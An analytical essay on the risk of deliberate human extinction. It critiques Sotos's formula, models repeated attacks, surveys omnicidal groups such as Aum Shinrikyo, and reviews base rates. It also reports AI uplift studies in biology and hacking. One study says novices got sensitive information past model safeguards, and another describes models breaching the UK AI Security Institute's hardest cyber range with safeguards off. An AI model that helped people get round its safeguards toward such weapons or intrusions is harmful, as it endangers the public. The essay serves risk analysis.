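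The 3.8-year figure has a bigger problem, because he describes designing a weapon as a search through an enormous number of possible genomes. If one of them could end civilization, he says, we survive only because nobody has found it, which he calls "security by obscurity". He also says that only people who know how to collapse civilization count towards E. Together, these claims imply that E is zero today. It would jump when somebody found such a genome, and would then depend on how many people learned of it and could use it. The 3.8-year figure therefore applies to a world in which every experienced geneticist already knows of one.

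Such a world could arrive quickly, much as the secret got out in Bostrom's story about Szilard. We can't predict from a count of publications whether or when it will. If the figure had been right since the start of 2016, civilization would have had about a 14 per cent chance of lasting to the end of 2026.

Sotos considers the objection that an attacker would need money as well as knowledge. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had at least a billion dollars. If each had a one in a million chance per year of creating such a plague, the median time until one of them did so would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15 per cent chance a year instead, the median would drop to 4.2 years.

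This answers the objection, because a single very dangerous person can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. But it also shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Counting billionaires instead of geneticists changes the answer from 3.8 years to 251, and including one hypothetical billionaire brings it back down. Sotos adds that a molecular geneticist he knew in 2014 thought a billion dollars would be enough for someone with that training to kill 95 per cent of humankind, which would leave some 400 million people alive.

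### What happens when the assumptions fail

P is the chance that a capable person succeeds in ending civilization in a given year, which is lower than the chance that they try unless every attempt works. If one capable person in a million tries each year and one attempt in a hundred works, P is one in a hundred million, and the median survival time with 180,000 such people is about 385 years. Using the rate of attempts as P would assume that every attempt succeeds, which in this example would make the survival time 100 times too short.

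Many attempts to cause human extinction with a virus would probably fail for biological reasons. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, explain that epidemics tend to limit themselves because transmission gets harder as the population thins out. Even a virus engineered to be far more lethal would therefore probably not kill everyone, in their view, although they think further engineering might overcome this limit.

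Sotos replies that the record of natural diseases can't rule out a much worse artificial one. Natural microbes evolved only to reproduce, whereas a weapon designer would select for other traits. Even in nature, a single fungus has driven many amphibian species extinct. He is right that nobody can rule out such a microbe, but that doesn't mean 180,000 people could make one.

Sotos also thinks one in a million is probably too low a value for P, which would make the true survival time shorter than his formula gives. He offers no measurement of P. He accounts for differences between people by counting someone three times as dangerous as the rest as three people, which works as long as nobody's P is above about 0.1.

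The calculation assumes that people act independently, and they often don't. They share ideologies, read the same research and copy one another's crimes. If the 180,000 people belonged to groups of ten that always acted together, there would be only 18,000 separate decisions, and the median time to disaster would be ten times as long.

A related error is to use a single best guess for P when its value is uncertain, which overstates the danger, often by a lot. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that P is two in a million and a 50 per cent chance that it is zero, because the weapon turns out to be impossible. The average is still one in a million. Putting that average into the formula gives a 17 per cent chance that civilization survives ten years, but the correct figure in this case is 51 per cent.

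Dependence can also make things worse, because copycats may attack at the same time and together overwhelm defences that would have coped with each attack separately. There are then fewer bad years than the formula predicts, but they are deadlier, so catastrophe could become less likely overall but more likely to kill everyone if it happens.

The prediction of eventual extinction depends most on the assumption that E and P never change, though in reality both do. If they stay constant at any values above zero, the chance of survival eventually falls towards zero, even if P is one in a trillion.

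If technology gets cheaper and E grows, the formula is too optimistic. With 3,000 people, the median is 231 years if their number stays constant, but about 41 years if it doubles every decade. If instead E stays constant and P falls by 2 per cent a year, because governments get better at policing or laboratories get better at preventing accidents, the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Civilization then has about an 86 per cent chance of never ending in this way, so there is no median.

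If the hazard starts high enough, reducing it slowly won't protect civilization. With 180,000 people able to cause disaster, the hazard would have to fall by about a quarter every year to give civilization an even chance of lasting.

Sotos believes the numbers can be changed. He says that efforts to limit E and P have contained nuclear weapons for 75 years, and he wants similar efforts for biotechnology. But he expects defence to lag. A microbe can spread widely before anyone develops and distributes a countermeasure. Repairing living things takes more understanding than harming them, and a treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. Defenders must also prepare for every target an attacker might pick.

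These are good reasons to doubt that a vaccine would arrive in time to save a modern economy. They are weaker reasons to doubt that anyone would survive, because people can avoid an infection without understanding it. Sotos acknowledges that physical distancing was powerful against Covid, but warns that it might fail against a disease that spread over long distances or stayed hidden for years.

### When an attack leaves survivors

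The formula stops at the first successful attack. Any survivors may face further attacks, but there would be fewer people left to carry them out.

In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Cooper tries to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations although there should be many. He argues that every species that reaches the space age will soon learn to engineer its own biology, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. If the pathogen is less deadly, the outcome can be very different, however many people can make it.

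Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attack kills half of the people alive, that each person has a one in ten million chance per year of launching one, and that the population grows by 2 per cent a year. Ten billion people would initially launch 1,000 attacks a year. Because each person's chance is fixed, that rate would halve each time the population halved. If the rate stayed at 1,000 a year instead, 33 attacks would reduce ten billion people to one or two in about twelve days.

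This feedback slows the decline and then stops it. Ignoring births, the first ten halvings take about a year and leave some ten million people, who launch about one attack a year between them. The next five halvings take about three decades and leave roughly 300,000. (A real epidemic needs months to spread, so the early part of this timetable is artificially fast.)

By then attacks are so rare that births can make up for them. A population growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years, so an attack that kills half of it every 35 years cancels out the growth. About 290,000 people would produce attacks at that rate, since 290,000 times one in ten million is about 0.029 attacks a year. The population hovers around this size because attacks become more frequent as it grows and rarer as it shrinks.

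If every attack killed exactly half the population, humanity would take many millions of years to fall below 5,000 people. The population would have to halve about six more times than births could make up for, and each halving would make attacks half as frequent.

Attacks that vary in severity are much more dangerous than identical attacks with the same average severity. Suppose each attack is equally likely to kill any share of the population, from nobody to everybody. With N people alive, the chance that a given attack leaves fewer than 5,000 is 5,000 divided by N. The number of attacks per year is N divided by ten million. Multiplying the two cancels N and gives a chance of one in 2,000 every year, whether there are ten billion people or 100,000. The population would therefore fall below 5,000 after about 2,000 years on average. For a limit of 1,000 people, the chance is one in 10,000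 every year, and the average time is about 10,000 years. In this version, an exceptionally severe attack causes the extinction, and ordinary attacks keep the population small until then.

Deadlier attacks also bring the population closer to extinction. In the following figures, the growth rate and the chance per person stay the same, but the share of people each attack kills varies.

| Share killed by each attack | Average population | Average time between attacks | Left after an attack on the average population |
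|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 290,000 | 35 years | About 140,000 |
| 90% | About 86,000 | 116 years | About 8,600 |
| 99% | About 43,000 | 233 years | About 430 |

Attacks in the bottom row are more than two centuries apart, but a single one may leave too few survivors for humanity to continue. In the top row, most people live through at least one attack that kills half the world's population, but humanity survives.

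### One arsenal, two futures

The contrast with Sotos's model is clearest when both models use the same numbers. If ten billion people each have a one in ten million chance of attacking in a given year, E × P is 1,000 a year. Sotos's formula then gives a median survival time of about six hours, and if the ending it describes is extinction, nobody is left after the first day or so. If each attack instead kills half of those alive, people still have descendants thousands of years later, but the population is small and further attacks keep reducing it.

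Civilization ends almost immediately in both models, but they differ on what a single attack does. In Sotos's model, an attack is final by definition, so the number of attackers determines how long humanity lasts. If most attacks leave survivors, the number of attackers changes with the population, and extinction requires an attack much worse than usual. Knowing that a weapon has spread to ten billion people therefore doesn't tell us which outcome to expect.

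It is implausible, though, that each of the 290,000 survivors of the halving attacks would be as likely to launch another attack as a person was in a world of ten billion, with its universities, factories and supply chains. If attacks require an industrial society, they would stop long before the population fell that far.

If making the weapon took a society of at least 100 million people (an invented threshold), the first seven halvings would reduce the population to about 78 million, and the attacks would stop. Once the population had grown back to 100 million, attacks would resume at about ten a year, and one would halve it again within a few weeks. The population would then swing between 50 million and 100 million, with a disaster roughly every 35 years. That future would still be dreadful, but it would have a couple of hundred times as many people as the world of 290,000, and they would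 be much further from extinction.

Some of the model's errors make it understate the risk. Survivors of a collapse might not sustain population growth of 2 per cent a year. At 0.2 per cent, the population at which growth offsets deaths from attacks falls to about 29,000 in the original model, with an attack about every 350 years. Weapons made before the collapse might also remain usable, so attacks could continue even when nobody could make new ones.

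The feedback also depends on why people attack. It works if attackers are a fixed share of the population and each acts once, because of rage, delusion or an accident. A group that wanted everyone dead would have reason to prepare several attacks in advance and continue after the first. It would not become less active because the population had halved, and a few members might be enough to undo the protection that a smaller population gives.

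## How many people could and would try to kill everyone

Nobody has counted the people who would keep attacking until no one was left. The evidence includes a small literature on their motives, a short list of past cases, and some recent experiments that bear on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could give such people the skills they lack.

### Who would want no survivors

The philosopher Émile Torres, who devised the example of 500 people with doomsday buttons, has done the most to classify the people who might try to kill everyone. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres asks readers to choose between two worlds. In one, almost everybody can get many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In the other, there is a single such weapon, and only a quarter of the population can get it. Torres then adds that pacifists live in the first world and psychopaths in the second, which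 makes the first seem safer despite its many weapons.

The risk therefore depends on whether people would use the weapons as well as on how many there are. But even pacifists could destroy the world by accident. If eight billion of them each had a doomsday button, each person's chance of pressing it by accident would have to be below about one in a trillion per year for their world to have an even chance of lasting a century.

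*Agential Risks* (Torres 2016) lists five kinds of agent that might destroy the world on purpose: superintelligent machines, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists, and "idiosyncratic" attackers with a private grievance, such as school shooters. The later Bulletin article adds negative utilitarians, who believe morality is only about reducing suffering. Some versions of that view imply that it would be best if nobody existed.

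Few of these would want extinction. Torres points out that a person who does must want everyone else dead and not mind dying too. That excludes most states and political terrorists, who want to rule or liberate people. Some religious groups have wanted to destroy the world, and others have killed themselves, as 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult did in 1997. Torres found no notable group that wanted to do both.

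*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) later classified such people according to four aims. The examples in the table come from *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman 2023), a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity.

| Aim | Example | Who would be left |
|---|---|---|
| Killing much of humanity | Pentti Linkola, a Finnish activist who said he would give his own life to press a button that killed millions | Most people |
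| Destroying civilization | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted to end industrial society | Those able to live without industry |
| Starting an apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | The chosen few |
| Causing extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humanity a cancer to remove from the planet | Nobody |

An American group called RISE falls between the last two rows. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, it operated in Chicago in the 1970s and wanted to destroy humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally conscious revolutionaries. Its members did not want extinction, but they might have caused it if they had killed everyone else and then been too few to repopulate the Earth.

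Accidents, extortion and war can all kill vast numbers of people even though nobody involved has any of these aims. A laboratory worker who accidentally lets a germ escape doesn't want anyone to die. An extortionist needs living victims to pay, and a government at war hopes to have a country left to govern. Any of them could kill more people than they meant to. Torres asks how a state could know exactly how many nuclear missiles would cripple the world's governments without also causing a nuclear winter. But unlike an omnicidal actor, none of them has much reason to look for a weapon that would reach the last survivors.

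### Aum Shinrikyo

The usual example of a group that tried to end the world is Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed thirteen people and injured thousands, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman. The cult had earlier tried to make biological weapons, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls this the most extensive known programme of its kind by a non-state group.

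The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. Asahara at first said that his followers would prevent an apocalypse, later that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary elections of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

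It then spent millions more on weapons. Some of the ideas were fantasy, such as an earthquake machine and giant mirrors in space, but the biological programme had a partly scientific basis. Its head had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. They produced tons of material and spread it in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, no one fell ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

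Bleek thinks the cult most probably never obtained dangerous organisms. If it had, he expects it would have failed at a later stage. Asahara's own explanation was that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

The cult's failure is reassuring because money and training were not enough, but much of the failure came from bungling that another group might avoid. The cult also had plenty of time to correct its mistakes. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

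Aum probably did not want human extinction. The literature review *Who shapes global risk* describes the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer's interviews with members after the attack, some of them in prison. He concluded that they expected others to cause a nuclear apocalypse, and hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Bleek disagrees about who was supposed to start the apocalypse, but in both accounts the cult expected its members to survive.

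### Estimating how many are willing

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. A handful is roughly one person in a billion. Bostrom guessed that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, which is about a thousand times as many. The gap is plausible because wanting to destroy a city is different from wanting to kill everyone, but neither figure was measured.

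One rough check is how often people who already have the means to kill many others use them. An airline pilot can kill everyone on board within minutes, and a few have done it on purpose. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on the plane. Investigators have blamed about half a dozen airliner crashes since the early 1980s on a pilot's deliberate act, although others dispute some of those findings.

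The following rough calculation uses assumed round numbers and is not a published estimate. If there were an average of 200,000 airline pilots over forty years, that would make eight million pilot-years. Six crashes in that time is about one per 1.3 million pilot-years, close to the one in a million that Sotos assumed without measuring it. The pilots' rate, applied to everyone alive, would give about 6,000 people a year.

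This figure is unreliable. Airlines screen their pilots and usually put two in the cockpit, so the rate among unscreened people acting alone could be higher. On the other hand, crashing a plane takes a few minutes in a machine somebody else built, while making a weapon takes months or years, during which a person may recover, lose interest or attract attention. The rate is also based on only six cases, so one or two disputed findings change it a good deal.

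The largest problem with this estimate is that these pilots wanted to die or to kill the people on board, and there is no sign that any of them wanted to end humanity. If one in a thousand would have killed everyone on Earth given the chance, the estimate falls from 6,000 people a year to six. That fraction is a pure guess, and the result depends entirely on it.

The rate could also change. Torres expects environmental decline to produce more ecoterrorists and apocalyptic movements, and cites a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. I don't think polls like this are much help, since almost none of those people want to hasten his return through violence.

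Belief in a coming apocalypse is also a poor guide to who within violent groups would try to kill everyone. *Who shapes global risk* cites research showing that groups such as Islamic State increase or reduce their apocalyptic talk to suit recruitment and morale.

A better warning sign is an attack by someone whose beliefs could motivate killing everyone. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. In 2025, a man attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs with a conventional bomb. *Who shapes global risk* links the attack to "efilism", a related ideology that opposes all birth.

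### Ability and motive in the same person

A willing person is a danger to humanity only if he or she is also able, or can recruit people who are. Sotos's doubtful count of people with the relevant skill is 180,000, about one in 44,000 of the world's population. If skill and motive are unrelated, the estimate of six willing people a year implies that someone with both appears about once in 7,400 years. The unadjusted pilot figure of 6,000 willing people a year implies one about every seven years.

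Many people think that those who could kill everyone are less likely than others to try. Learning a difficult science takes years of patience and cooperation, and those who manage it usually have careers, colleagues and something to lose. Despair and delusion make such work harder. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known defender of this view, argues that very few people have both the brilliance to carry out such an attack and the wish to cause indiscriminate destruction.

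There are exceptions. Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor. Torres cites research that found members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, to be mostly well-educated men at ease with technology. Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt comparable to Aum's. In 2001, somebody posted letters containing dangerous bacteria to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, but the suspect died before any trial. These cases show that skilled people can want to kill, though none of these people is known to have wanted human extinction.

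Kallenborn and Ackerman give a different reason for optimism. At present, one person could hardly cause human extinction alone, and a group must share a motive. Far fewer belief systems could unite a group around extinction than could lead an individual to seek it. Aum's example weakens this argument somewhat. About a dozen people in its inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were helping to make. A group may therefore need only a few members who know the plan.

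Powerful organizations, by contrast, have plenty of ability but little motive. *Who shapes global risk* describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a biological attacker must get through a series of steps, from the first idea to global spread, without being caught. Weak attackers are more numerous, but in the model a strong attacker is more likely to complete all the steps.

Suppose, for illustration, that killing everyone takes ten steps. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance at each step has one chance in ten billion of completing them all, and a million such attackers together have one chance in 10,000. A single organization with an 80 per cent chance at each step has an 11 per cent chance of completing them all, so it would be more dangerous than the million amateurs if it wanted to try. This is why a murderous dictator or a trusted insider may matter more than another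 thousand lone fanatics.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 Pinker accepted a $400 bet from the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees predicted that a single act of bioterror or "bioerror", an accident with the same effect as a terror attack, would begin before the end of 2020 and kill or injure a million people within six months. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Pinker replied that people overestimate the odds of disasters they can easily imagine.

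Covid arrived before the bet's deadline, so the outcome depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory accident or from nature, which scientists still dispute. UnHerd reported in 2021 that the deadline had passed without a settlement. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, later expected Rees to pay at the end of the year, but thought that would be the wrong result. In the version of his article published in The Spectator as *Wuhan wager*, Rees worries that identifying a villain would inflame relations between the United States and China.

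We can learn little about omnicidal actors from the bet, whoever wins it. If Rees is right about Covid, it was an accident rather than an attack. If Pinker wins, that is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because he would have had about a 70 per cent chance of winning even if such an event had a 10 per cent chance of happening every year. The bet's threshold of a million casualties is also only about one in 8,000 people.

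### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

If few people have both the ability and the motive to kill everyone, a tool that gives everyone the ability could be very dangerous even if it makes no one more violent. In the example with six willing people a year, someone both willing and skilled appears once every 7,400 years. If AI made everyone as capable as the 180,000 experts, six such people would appear every year.

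The largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they were trying to make is not known to cause disease.

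Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. But the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but the actual rates were 5 and 7 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

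Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

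The work was easier in the trial than it would be for an attacker, because Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial used models that are now well over a year old, so its results are probably too low as a measure of the danger from current AI. Even the nine people who succeeded only followed a known design for a harmless virus, which is very far from designing a disease that nobody survives.

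AI helps much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Almost 90 per cent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice. The tests measured knowledge and problem-solving and didn't require participants to make anything.

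Small gains could matter a great deal if they applied to every step of a long project. Hong and colleagues' more exact estimate for a typical task is that AI multiplies an amateur's chance of success by 1.42. If it did so at each of the ten steps, the chance of completing all ten would rise about 33-fold, but only to about three in a billion. At the top of their range, a factor of 2.62, the chance would rise about 15,000-fold, and a million amateurs could expect one or two successes. At the bottom of the range, it would fall to a twentieth of the chance without AI.

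The gains did not multiply like this in the trial. The estimated benefit for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, slightly less than for one typical task. Advice also may not help at all with the last step, which for someone trying to kill everyone is reaching every person.

### Hacking tests and open models

The most dramatic recent results are in hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Human experts spent five months building the network. The fastest break-in took 5 hours 18 minutes,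 according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for a successful run by the newer model. It also lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

- The models' safeguards were off.
- The network had automatic protection, but no security team watching and responding.
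- One of the standard Windows defences was off, and the software lacked recent security updates.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no login details.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. In a separate assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none in the hardest category.

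These tests show that a skill which used to require experts is becoming easier to obtain, but they don't measure how many people an intruder could kill. Neither do the thresholds that AI companies use to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A model could pass that threshold and still be no use to someone who wants to cause extinction.

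Safeguards can keep some of this ability from people who would misuse it, but only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its maker then can't monitor it or take it back. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to AISI. The gap has since narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI thinks open-weight models could match the December results in 2027.

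That leaves defenders little time to prepare for attacks on computers. A biological weapon, however, would still require laboratory work. An omnicidal person without the necessary skills would have to learn them, automate the work or, like Aum's leaders, find followers who do it without knowing what it is for.

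## What the historical record can and cannot show

Sotos had to guess how dangerous each capable person is, because nobody has ever ended a global civilization on purpose. History might supply better numbers, but humans have never gone extinct, so any base rate has to come from something only partly comparable, such as our ancestors' survival, the worst epidemics or the extinction of other species. The estimate depends heavily on which comparison one picks.

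### The survival of the genus Homo

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could have been. If the risk is a steady μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the true risk was almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the true risk was probably lower than that too.

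The genus Homo, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct humans, is about two million years old. With that longer record, the "probably lower" limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

Using the genus Homo favors a low estimate of risk, since every species in it except ours has died out. But the fossils of the other species don't suggest a much higher risk. Homo erectus lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the typical species on the human branch of the family tree lasted about 970,000 years, after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

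Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects that the calculation assumes a constant risk. Even if eruptions and asteroids are the same as ever, they would now hit a civilization that depends on worldwide trade and infrastructure, and we can infer little from Stone Age survival about how it would cope. This is a strong objection to using the figure for collapse, but a weaker one for extinction, which would also require the deaths of the people who depend least on that infrastructure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse, for example when travel spreads a disease. They calculate that a natural disease could pose a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction only if modern conditions had made such diseases at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times, as dangerous.

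Our ancestors' survival puts no limit on the danger from weapons they didn't have, but it does show how much the risk would have to rise for the majority claim to be true. An even chance of extinction within a century requires a risk of 0.7 per cent a year, which is some 6,000 times the limit of 1 in 870,000.

### Disasters that killed a tenth of humanity

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collects wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters from Wikipedia's lists. Since 1500, 11 have killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than a decade, or about one every 50 years. Disasters ten times as deadly seem to be about ten times as rare, so he estimates that a disaster kills 10 per cent of humanity once every 500 years, which is a 0.2 per cent chance each year.

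That rate comes from the trend, because no disaster he counts since 1500 killed a tenth of humanity. A draft of the essay, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists only two that ever did, both epidemics. The Plague of Justinian killed 14.9 per cent in the sixth century and the Black Death 27.2 per cent in the fourteenth. Two in two thousand years is 0.1 per cent a year, which is close to his estimate given how rough the death tolls are.

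This count leaves out slower disasters. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, find that the deadliest conflict relative to world population was China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed up to 19 per cent of humanity over about a century. Ancient figures like this are doubtful. Historians long estimated the toll of China's An Lushan rebellion from tax censuses, and part of the apparent loss may be due to there being fewer officials left to count people. The epidemics that followed Columbus may also belong among these slower disasters. The geographer Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 90 per cent of the people of the Americas had died by 1600, roughly a tenth of humanity.

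On this generous count, four disasters have each killed a tenth of humanity, and none killed everyone. But if each had had a 53 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have had a 5 per cent chance of surviving all four. The count alone therefore can't establish that the probability of extinction, given such a disaster, is below one half. The four disasters also had causes unlike a deliberate attempt to kill everyone.

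### Newcomers that wiped out whole populations

Disease has killed a far larger share of some populations than worldwide averages show. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite estimates that European diseases killed 86 per cent of the Massachusett, 95 per cent of the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98 per cent of the Western Abenaki. Death rates were highest where several diseases arrived together among people with no immunity to them.

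This is probably the closest precedent for an engineered epidemic, and it is alarming because nobody had designed the germs. Even so, some people survived, and Abenaki communities still exist in Vermont and Quebec. The same 98 per cent loss worldwide would leave more than 160 million people alive.

The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Researchers still argue about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers contributed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our ancestors probably drove some other human species extinct.

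Many large animals fared no better. Steinhardt reports that a mammal species normally has about a 4 per cent chance of dying out over 40,000 years. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34 per cent died out, mostly because of human hunting and partly because of a changing climate. The losses were 66 per cent in North America but only 5 per cent in southern Africa and Arabia, where animals had evolved alongside humans. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have died out since 1900, whereas natural rates would produce nine extinctions by 2050.

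Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because they starve when the prey gets rare. Likewise, a germ that kills too many of its hosts runs out of new ones to infect. Humans could keep hunting a species until it was gone because they ate many other kinds of food. A germ can also escape this limit by living in a second species that it doesn't kill.

People who attack other people differ from mammoth hunters because they belong to the species they are killing. Their weapon might outlast them, but the hunting stops when they die. An artificial rival would be closer to the mammoth hunters, and Steinhardt notes that AI, like past killers, can copy itself, adapt and coordinate.

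### Earlier weapons that spread

Guns have spread much further than any weapon of mass destruction. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that civilians owned 857 million guns at the end of 2017. The United Nations counted 464,000 homicides that year, more than half of them with firearms. That is roughly one gun homicide for every 3,400 civilian guns, far above the one in a million that Sotos assumed for civilization-ending attacks. This dreadful, steady toll doesn't threaten the species because each gun kills so few people.

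The Musket Wars in New Zealand came closer to what Bostrom fears. In the early nineteenth century, some Māori tribes obtained muskets before others and attacked those without them. Historians roughly estimate that about 20,000 people died in a population of perhaps 100,000. As a share of the islands' population, that exceeds Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The fighting died down in the 1830s, partly because by then nearly every tribe had muskets.

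So the spread of a weapon caused a disaster and later helped to end it. This gives some support to people who expect stabilization, but the balance depended on tribes that feared retaliation and wanted to live, so it would not have restrained someone who wanted everyone dead.

### What survival since 1945 proves

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without going extinct. When an event has never happened in n years, statisticians often use the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on its yearly risk at 3 divided by n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 81 years, that limit is about 3.7 per cent. If the risk had been that high every year, humanity would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving until now.

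A limit of 3.7 per cent a year excludes very little, because a constant risk at that level would make extinction almost certain within a century. The same limit applies to catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, because none has happened since 1945 either.

The record is also weak evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. The chance of 81 years without extinction is 99 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent, and 44 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only 2.2, although over a century the two risks imply a 1 per cent and a 63 per cent chance of extinction. Somebody who thought them equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 69 per cent. The evidence would favour the lower risk by 20 to one only after about 300 years of survival, in the 2240s.

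Baum quotes a formula that gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It divides one by three times the number of years without a failure, which gives 0.41 per cent for 81 years. The comparisons so far would have very different implications if they applied to humanity over the next century.

| Comparison | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Homo's survival of natural hazards | Probably below 1 in 870,000 | Probably below 0.012% |
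| A typical species | About 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| Mammals as humans spread | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 81 nuclear years, Baum's formula | 0.41% | 34% |
| 81 nuclear years, upper limit | 3.7% | 98% |

The last two figures are high because the record is short, and they would fall every year even if the world became no safer. In *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), the physicist Fergus Simpson warns against using recent landmarks this way. We can always find a recent event to start counting from, so a short count since then is no sign that the end is near.

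A record without catastrophes can also include narrow escapes. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, those odds would put that year's extinction risk at more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk (1 in 14,000) and more than 250 times their strictest (1 in 870,000).

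The 81 years are also limited as evidence about proliferated technology, because only a handful of governments have owned the most destructive weapons in that time. We have no data on a world in which millions of people own them.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Another approach is to fit a curve to disasters of every size and extend it to one that kills everyone. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson pioneered this for wars, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested his ideas on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fit a power law. The chance that a war exceeds x deaths is proportional to x^(−0.53), so a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

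Few everyday quantities are distributed this way. Clauset explains that if Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

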